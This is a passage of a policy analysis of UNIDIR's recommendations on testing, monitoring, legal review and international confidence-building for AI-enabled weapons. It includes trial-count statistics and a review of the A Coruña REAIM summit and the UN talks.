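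In the guidelines, UNIDIR asks states to explain in their strategies which uses of AI in weapons they permit, limit or prohibit, and to train users in the technical limits of their systems. The sheet would turn the general policy into an instruction for one model. After an accident, investigators could also use it to see whether the commander had ignored a limit or the testers had set it too broadly.

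Porter and colleagues suggest widening such limits step by step. They compare difficult systems to medical residents, who train in all the skills but at first practise only the less risky ones under supervision. The drone might start by sending alerts without being able to attack. It would record the vehicles it would have attacked, and testers would compare these choices with what they later learned about each vehicle. If the record was good enough, the armed force could allow a riskier function or reduce supervision. UNIDIR also recommends phased and controlled deployment.

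This method produces data from real missions without the danger of real attacks, but an enemy has little reason to deceive a drone that never shoots. The alert-only record could therefore make the drone look safer than it would be once people started using decoys against it.

### Monitoring and incident logs

A test report describes one version of the software at one time. UNIDIR asks states to keep evaluating systems in operational use and to develop ways to flag changes in a system's parameters or performance that could affect its compliance with humanitarian law.

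A state can check this by asking for a regular monitoring report. The report could show the share of images that fell outside the operating limits, the share of alerts that an independent source confirmed, and any change in either. The state might require commanders to ground the drone if more than 5 per cent of a week's images fall outside the limits. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but any figure would be better than asking staff to watch for "significant" change. Some of the numbers in the report could also appear on the operator's screen as the data-quality indicators that Kostopoulos asked about.

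Monitoring can miss errors because an armed force often never learns what a vehicle really was. If soldiers check only the alerts, they can estimate how many were false but not how many trucks the drone missed. To estimate that, people would need to examine a random sample of the video that produced no alert. The US Department of Defense lists the rapid pace of configuration changes among the difficulties of testing, so the report should name the software version behind each figure, and figures for an old version shouldn't count as evidence for a new one.

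UNIDIR recommends a system for recording incidents, including the key facts, the people and organisations involved, how they reacted and what procedures were in place. Persi Paoli and Afina note that militaries already use logbooks and after-action reviews to govern how soldiers use their equipment. A log for the drone would also need to contain the images, scores, position data, software version and operator's decision, because investigators could not otherwise determine whether a painted truck or a poisoned model caused the incident.

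Porter and colleagues propose that systems have a built-in infrastructure for recording data about themselves, with a secure way to collect, store and share it. This would help with testing, training and command decisions as well as accidents. A weapon that destroys itself when it attacks would have to send the record first, which may be impossible under jamming or radio silence. A state could therefore require a complete record of every practice flight and as much as the communications link allows in combat.

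It would be better to judge an incident log by how complete it is than by how few incidents it contains, because units could keep the number low by not reporting them. During exercises, inspectors could stage 20 failures without telling the staff who keep the log, then count how many appear in it within a week. UNIDIR suggests regular exercises to test incident response and leaves open whether insiders or outsiders should run them, since outsiders are more independent but the information is sensitive. Inspectors with security clearance from another part of the government might be an acceptable compromise.

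### Legal review

The legal review of a new weapon should bring this evidence together. UNIDIR recommends that states conduct these reviews while they buy, test and adopt AI systems, repeat them periodically, and give reviewers clear guidelines and benchmarks for compliance.

An auditor would ask for the signed review. It should state which software version and uses it covers, which test results the lawyers relied on, and which changes require a new review. A new model, sensor or type of target would clearly require one. For a drone that keeps learning, the state could limit how much the current version's results on a fixed set of test images may differ from the reviewed version's.

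The lawyers still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* raises the question of whether test results are enough to explain what an AI system does. It also discusses the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If nobody can predict the outcome of an AI-enabled attack process, or determine with acceptable reliability whether it complies with the rule, it is uncertain whether the process is lawful. There is no agreed number for "acceptable reliability". An auditor can verify that the lawyers chose a standard and applied it, but not that a court would agree with them.

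Legal reviews are also hard to check independently. According to Spazian and colleagues, states in the GGE on LAWS have noted that reviews are secret and that practice differs from state to state. A state can improve its own checking without publishing anything, for example by having a second legal team examine some of the reviews without seeing the first team's conclusions.

### What 300 successful trials prove

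Suppose that the drone passes the test with 300 pictures of buses. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the result does not rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent. A drone with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass such a test only about 5 per cent of the time. Stricter limits soon require very large tests:

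| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

UNIDIR considers acceptance tests particularly important when a small state buys a foreign system, and the 59 trials may be useful if that state can run only a short one. But a failure rate of just under 5 per cent would still be very dangerous if each failure meant an attack on a bus.

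A rule that allows no failures will also often reject good systems. A drone with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would complete 300 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. The ministry could allow one failure, but would then need 473 trials for the same assurance. It has to choose the rule before the test begins, because even a poor drone will eventually pass if the ministry keeps testing until it gets 300 successes in a row.

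The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers take 30 pictures of the same bus on each of ten flights, and the drone gets either all 30 or none of them right on each flight, they have run ten independent trials, not 300. Ten successes in ten trials rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent.

The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 285 of the 300 trials took place in clear air and 15 in smoke, the 15 successes rule out only a failure rate above 18 per cent in smoke. The overall limit of 1 per cent no longer applies if the enemy makes smoke more common. If the enemy uses an untested pattern, the 300 trials give no statistical limit on the failure rate against it.

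Testing each combination of conditions separately helps, but it takes many trials. Five factors, such as light, weather, terrain, height and jamming, with three levels each, give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. At 300 trials for each, the state needs 72,900 trials, and may have to repeat many of them after a software update. A state can run that many trials in simulation, but the results then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

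Knowing how a system makes decisions can also help testers draw conclusions about situations they haven't tested. Porter and colleagues argue that testers can't draw such conclusions about a black box, and they recommend building and checking a model of what causes a system's decisions. For example, Shaya found that a radar network relied on the ground around each vehicle, which is a reason to distrust it in new places before anyone tests it there.

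For attacks, Porter and colleagues suggest that testers estimate, in addition to the failure rate, how quickly an enemy can find a new way to exploit the system and how quickly its owner can counter it. Suppose a red team playing the enemy needs 10 days to find a pattern that hides trucks from a drone, and the armed force needs 20 days to notice the problem and install a fix. If the red team starts again after each fix, the drone is vulnerable for 20 of every 30 days. A state could limit how long noticing and fixing a problem may take, and rehearse the whole process once a year. The rehearsals would show whether the armed force could recover from a new attack, though they wouldn't predict what that attack would be.

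### Why "appropriate" has no number

Many of UNIDIR's recommendations fail the five-part test because they depend on terms such as "appropriate", "regular" or "to the extent possible". Predictability is the clearest case, since Holland Michel left its appropriate level to further study.

There are good reasons for leaving the number open. A weapon that attacks missiles over the sea doesn't need the same threshold as one that attacks vehicles near a town. UNIDIR also can't see the classified test results it would need to choose a sensible figure. Without an agreed way to measure it, a number would seem more precise than it was, and in 2021 Spazian and colleagues still described the development of metrics and standards for predictability and understandability as an open technical challenge.

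Politics is another reason not to set a universal threshold. UNIDIR wrote the guidelines for states with very different resources, some of which hadn't begun to draft a strategy, and presents a strategy as something to improve over time. A strict threshold might have discouraged those states from starting, while a lenient one could have left better-equipped armed forces with no reason to do more than it required.

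The drawback is that each ministry can declare its own weapon appropriate. To address a similar problem with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, CNAS recommends that policy offices and engineers translate a principle such as "equitability" into performance parameters that testers can assess. The same approach could work for predictability. Before a test, experienced operators would predict how the drone will classify 300 new images, and testers would measure how often the operators are right. This would measure only one aspect of predictability, but a state could start using it now.

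UNIDIR could also let each state set its own threshold and standardise the procedure for setting it. A named official would write down the threshold and the reasons for it before seeing any results, and the test office would keep a dated copy. If the ministry later lowered the threshold because the drone had failed, the auditor would see the change. The threshold could stay secret, which is often sensible because an enemy could use it to work out how much deception the drone can withstand.

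## Recommendations that depend on other states

A state has few ways to find out how well a rival has tested its drones. UNIDIR's proposals for international cooperation therefore rely mostly on what governments choose to tell each other about their policies, test methods and accidents. States have adopted only some of these proposals. In 2026, 45 states endorsed a text that mentions data poisoning by name, but the United States, China and Russia did not.

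### Why outsiders can't easily check data safeguards

Arms control works best with things that inspectors can count. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) cites the Vienna Document, a set of military commitments among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Its 1999 version limits how many times in three years a state may hold military activities with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks. A state would struggle to hide 900 tanks, but inspectors can't tell by looking at a drone whether its model has been poisoned.

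To judge the safeguards, foreign inspectors would need to see the model, the training images and the labels. The images would reveal which sites the state had photographed and which enemy vehicles it had few pictures of. An enemy with a copy of the model could compute patterns that hide trucks from the drone. Even a state with excellent safeguards has good reason to refuse inspection, so outsiders can learn little from a refusal.

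Software can also change after the inspectors leave. They could record a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and check it again on a later visit. They would have to read the drone's memory directly, because tampered software could report the old hash. Legitimate updates also limit what an inspection can cover. If a state replaces its model every month and inspectors come once a year, the version they examine is in service for about a twelfth of the time.

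Reporting a weakness can help an attacker. Suppose a state warns its neighbours that its drones mistake trucks with striped roofs for buses. Any neighbour could then paint stripes on the roofs of its own trucks before the state retrains the model. The state could wait to report the weakness until it has installed a fix, but other states with the same weakness would go unwarned for days or weeks.

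Cyber diplomacy has a similar problem, because outsiders struggle to monitor a state's cyber capabilities. Puscas calls self-reporting the cornerstone of multilateral work in that field. Multilateral work on military AI will probably depend on self-reporting too, at least between rivals.

### UNIDIR's project on confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are voluntary, so states can start on them before they agree about new law. UNIDIR planned its project on such measures for AI in two phases. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper, proposed to map the risks first and then consider how states might develop measures. Puscas's 2023 report completed the first phase. It covers the risks and expressly offers no options for measures.

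The 2024 report completed the second phase. In it, Puscas sorts existing measures by whether they promote transparency, cooperation or restraint, then lists ten ideas for AI with 16 ways to carry them out. At a closed workshop in late May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored each option from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. The table gives the average scores for half of the options.

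| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish general information on how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
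| Start a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a group of governmental experts on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates preferred options that required little of them. They found a national strategy, which a government can write without consulting other states, the most acceptable, and gave the two new institutions the lowest scores. Puscas suggests that small delegations may have worried about having another forum to attend. The differences are modest, and Puscas warns that a larger group of states might have scored the options differently.

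None of the 16 options on the list mentions training data, poisoning or spoofing, which is a serious gap. Incident reporting appears only as a topic that academics from different countries might discuss, so delegates never scored a reporting system between governments. Puscas mentions such a system elsewhere as a possible first step.

States also disagree about what such measures are for. Many states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons insist that voluntary measures must not replace it. The United Kingdom argued in 2023 that a binding instrument could not adequately provide what these measures offer. Puscas thinks this dispute may explain the middling score for a code of conduct, because a state that wants a treaty could weaken its case by supporting a code.

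### The 2025 road map

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, the first UN resolution on AI in the military domain, which invited states and organisations to submit their views. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) contains UNIDIR's response, a ten-step road map. It addresses one step to all UN members, two to regional organisations and seven to national governments and their armed forces.

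The first step is a UN process on military AI. States could use it to agree on principles, and later to develop these into voluntary norms with technical documents on matters such as test protocols. The researchers compare this to the UN's programme on small arms, which has a separate instrument on tracing weapons. They also list four kinds of confidence-building measure:

- voluntary exchanges of information
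- notification of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI
- joint groups of military experts who share good practice on safety
- a mechanism for reporting incidents and near misses.

The road map deals with data quality and manipulation only at the national level, where the researchers recommend verified, secure and representative datasets, partly to reduce the risk of "adversarial data manipulation". They don't propose that states warn each other about poisoned datasets, though the reporting mechanism could include such warnings.

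The recommendations also don't define an incident or a near miss. In the earlier example of a drone that surveys 1,000 vehicles, about 47 of its 95 alerts were false even without decoys. Reporting every false alert would overwhelm the system, but reporting only deaths would leave out most of the useful warnings. A workable threshold might cover any attack on the wrong target, any unintended border crossing and any confirmed tampering with training data.

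Regional organisations could start sooner. The road map encourages them to develop measures suited to local conditions, as the OSCE and the Organization of American States have already done for cyberspace. At the 2024 workshop, some delegates objected that small groups would form their own understandings of risk, which would be "impossible" to broaden later. Others regarded regional and global work as complementary. This seems more realistic, because two neighbours with a tense border need a telephone line even if other states haven't agreed on a definition of AI.

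### What the 2025 consultations found

*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports on five regional consultations that UNIDIR facilitated in 2025. Participants played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems: electronic warfare equipment, a swarm of surveillance drones or sea vehicles, and software to support commanders' decisions. For each system, they voted for three of ten assurance measures. The table shows the share of votes on the swarm that went to each of the four measures that most affect what outsiders learn about a system. If votes were spread evenly, each of the ten measures would receive 10 per cent.

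| Measure (share of the region's votes, %) | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's access to training data, test protocols and other information from before deployment | 15.2 | 17.4 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 18.2 |
| Supplier's disclosure of vulnerabilities found after the sale | 5.3 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
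| Regular audit by an independent third party | 4.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Access for the supplier to look for vulnerabilities in systems in use | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0 | 4.5 |

Afina calls the last measure a "supplier backdoor", a term unrelated here to the hidden triggers that poisoning can create. Participants wanted to see the supplier's data but gave few votes to measures that would let others examine the system once participants owned it. Some valued independent audits for missing expertise and public legitimacy but worried about confidentiality. They suggested vetting the auditor, giving the job to another government body or parliament, or looking for technical ways to protect secrets.

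Views of audits varied by region and system. For the decision-support software, audits received 16.1 per cent of the votes in Europe and North America. Participants had only three votes and a tight deadline, so a low share doesn't mean that they rejected a measure.

The samples were small, and Afina warns against treating the results as regional positions. The Latin American and Caribbean percentages fit a total of 24 votes, so only eight people may have voted, and each vote moved the result by about 4 percentage points. Afina overstates one finding on electronic warfare, saying that access to information, control of maintenance and consistent reliability had a substantial combined share in every region. In Europe and North America they received about 23 per cent, less than the 30 per cent that an even spread would give them.

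The exercise is most relevant to states that import their weapons. An importer can require access to training data in the contract, but another government's secrecy and export rules may bind the supplier. Many participants wanted to take over all maintenance, including retraining, but noted that they lacked the staff to do it.

In the second half of the exercise, which the European and North American group skipped for lack of time, participants dealt with the aftermath of an incident. They said they would suspend the system and send specialists to look for a malfunction or outside interference. They would also inform the public, neighbouring states and allies, and perhaps report the case internationally so that others could learn from it. They didn't settle who should lead a joint investigation.

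Participants from importing states also worried that if a contract doesn't settle who is liable after the sale, the buyer may have no effective legal claim against a foreign supplier. Data failures make such a claim harder to pursue, because investigators can't tell poisoning from an ordinary training error without the supplier's records.

### What another state could observe

The table sorts the proposals by how much an outsider could learn from them.

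| Proposal | What another state could observe | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Published policies and test procedures | The text and any changes to it | That testers follow it, or that a weapon passed |
| Incident notification | The message, and sometimes the event | The cause, or the number of unreported incidents |
| Exchange of practice | The methods that foreign experts describe | That their armed forces use these methods |
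| Joint exercises | How a weapon or its crew behaves that day | How it behaves in other conditions or after an update |
| Inspection of models or data | The files that the host provides | That the weapons in service use the same files |

Publishing test procedures is a sensible first step because a state can do it without revealing any results. A state could announce that it tests every target classifier in dust, in snow and against decoys, and that an office outside the weapon's programme runs the tests. But if it also published the error rate for each condition, an enemy could move its trucks when the classifier was most likely to fail. Other states would have to trust the announcement, but they could question a procedure that omitted an obvious test, such as one for false satellite signals.

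Incident notification is more valuable in a crisis. When the surveillance drone in Puscas's border scenario goes astray, the neighbour can see it on radar but cannot tell why it is there. A quick call could prevent a violent response without revealing anything about the model.

The neighbour may doubt such a call, because a state that was spying deliberately would make the same excuse. The call is more credible if the caller gives something up, for example by sharing the drone's last known position and agreeing that the neighbour may shoot it down. The two states would need to arrange this in advance, since the drone could cross the border while officials were still working out whom to call.

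Sharing practices can improve safeguards even without verification. Experts from rival states could compare ways to detect poisoned images in a public collection of civilian photographs, and each state could use the results at home. But a red team can use the same knowledge to design better attacks, so the experts would probably share more about record-keeping and test design than about attacks.

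Exercises give outsiders something physical to watch. Puscas notes that the UN's repository of military confidence-building measures includes invitations to observe demonstrations of new weapons. A host demonstrating an autonomous weapon could easily stage a success by choosing the weather and the targets. Observers would learn much more if they brought their own decoys, but so would any army planning to deceive the weapon. Table-top exercises avoid this problem because they don't use the weapon, and they can still show how each side would interpret a stray drone or a mistaken strike.

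Neither Puscas's 16 options nor the road map's list includes foreign inspection of models or datasets. Participants in the 2025 consultations did discuss dataset evaluations, audits and third-party reviews as ways to build confidence. These seem feasible between allies or between a buyer and a seller, because both sides want the weapon to work. The obstacles described above make them unlikely between adversaries for now.

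### Precedents in cyber and biological weapons diplomacy

The OSCE has the closest working model for reporting data weaknesses. Its 2016 list of cyber measures, which Puscas summarises, includes voluntary and responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and sharing information on available remedies. Members also name contact points, and their experts meet at least three times a year. Including remedies in a vulnerability report reduces the risk that it will help attackers.

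The comparison has limits because many states run the same commercial software, so a warning from one helps the others, whereas a target classifier built from secret images may have weaknesses that other systems don't share. Common interests are stronger where several armed forces start from the same public pre-trained model or buy from the same supplier. If one of them found a backdoor in such a model, the others could use the warning immediately. A reporting system could begin with these shared components and leave secret models for later.

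States may also agree on a measure and then make little use of it. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) usefully separates the formulation of the OSCE's measures from their implementation.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how self-reporting can fail. Its members exchange forms on matters such as laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine production. According to Puscas, they have submitted few forms, and inconsistently. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent problem. Time pressure and poor coordination between agencies can also lead a state to submit incorrect information unintentionally, which may create suspicion instead of reducing it. Scientific change can make the questions on the forms obsolete.

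Forms about training data would probably have the same difficulties. Asking how many training images were used would have made sense for a classifier in 2019, but the answer would reveal little about a classifier that a contractor adapted from a large public model. It would be better to ask whether the state records where its data came from, who checks the records and when they last did so.

Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states inside and outside the OSCE region should draw on that agreement for military AI. The agreement is a good model for advance notice of exercises and for visits by observers. It is less helpful for data, because a threshold such as 300 tanks has no obvious equivalent for a dataset, where 500 poisoned images are more dangerous than 50,000 clean ones.

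A report by UN experts on outer space suggests a useful test for any of these measures. As Puscas explains, states should ask who will carry out a measure, what it consists of, why it is useful, and when and how to carry it out. They should then ask the same questions about demonstrating that it has been carried out. UNIDIR's proposals for AI mostly cover what the measures are and why they are useful. The questions about demonstration are much harder to answer, for the same reasons that outside verification is hard.

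### What states endorsed in A Coruña

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series held outside the UN, took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action* (2026), calls on states in point 17 to strengthen measures that protect the integrity, availability and confidentiality of data, and to reduce the risks of "data compromise, poisoning or other manipulation".

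Point 17 doesn't name spoofing. The phrase "other manipulation" could include false sensor signals, but a government could also read it as covering only stored data. Point 15 promotes robust testing, with certification where appropriate, and recommends that states link each system to the uses for which they have tested it. Point 16 covers legal reviews.

These are good principles, but they lack the measures and pass marks that the five-part test requires. Other states would also find it hard to observe compliance. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, the document encourages states to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government choose to share almost nothing.

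Dawn reports that only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration at first. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Ukraine. About 60 had endorsed the previous summit's document. The drop may have little to do with data or testing. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) quotes no objection to either and attributes some of the hesitation to tensions between the United States and its European allies.

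UNIDIR's influence on the text is hard to establish. UNIDIR facilitated the consultations before the summit and says it launched Afina's report there (UNIDIR, 2026). Afina writes that South Korea, the host of the 2024 summit, drew on an earlier round of regional consultations for that summit's document. This is evidence that UNIDIR helped collect views that reached a summit text, but it comes from UNIDIR itself and concerns what states said more than what UNIDIR's researchers found.

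No document seems to connect the wording of point 17 to UNIDIR's studies. Puscas's 2023 report and the summit text both refer to integrity, availability and confidentiality, but these are standard terms in computer security. A representative of Spain's National Cryptologic Center also warned at the summit about poisoned datasets, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*.

HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* states that the outcome document refers to a report by another body, the Global Commission on REAIM, a group of experts that the Netherlands established. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds that the document nevertheless left out three of the commission's five core recommendations. RSIS also doubts whether there will be a fourth summit. Without one, states would need another forum to follow up on point 17.

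### Decisions at the UN

The General Assembly is one such place. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the Secretary-General published a first report on military AI in 2025 and that the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. The exchanges resemble the first step in UNIDIR's road map, but they are much less than the regular process it recommends, and the resemblance doesn't prove that UNIDIR caused them.

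According to Argüello (2026), a later General Assembly resolution, 80/58, reaffirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, which it defines to include evaluation, testing, procurement and decommissioning. This supports the idea that a state's legal duties begin before it deploys a weapon, but the resolution doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026),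 which summarises Guardian reporting, the mandate is for states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

The press accounts describe the deadline, the decision rule and the legal status of the future text, but no agreed provision on data, spoofing or testing. The decision gives states an opportunity to negotiate UNIDIR's recommendations on these subjects, but it is not evidence that they have accepted them. Testing may be easier to agree on than inspection, since the delegates at UNIDIR's workshop found the exchange of test practice highly acceptable and the A Coruña text already promotes testing. But all 128 parties to the convention would have to accept the result, including those that opposed binding rules.
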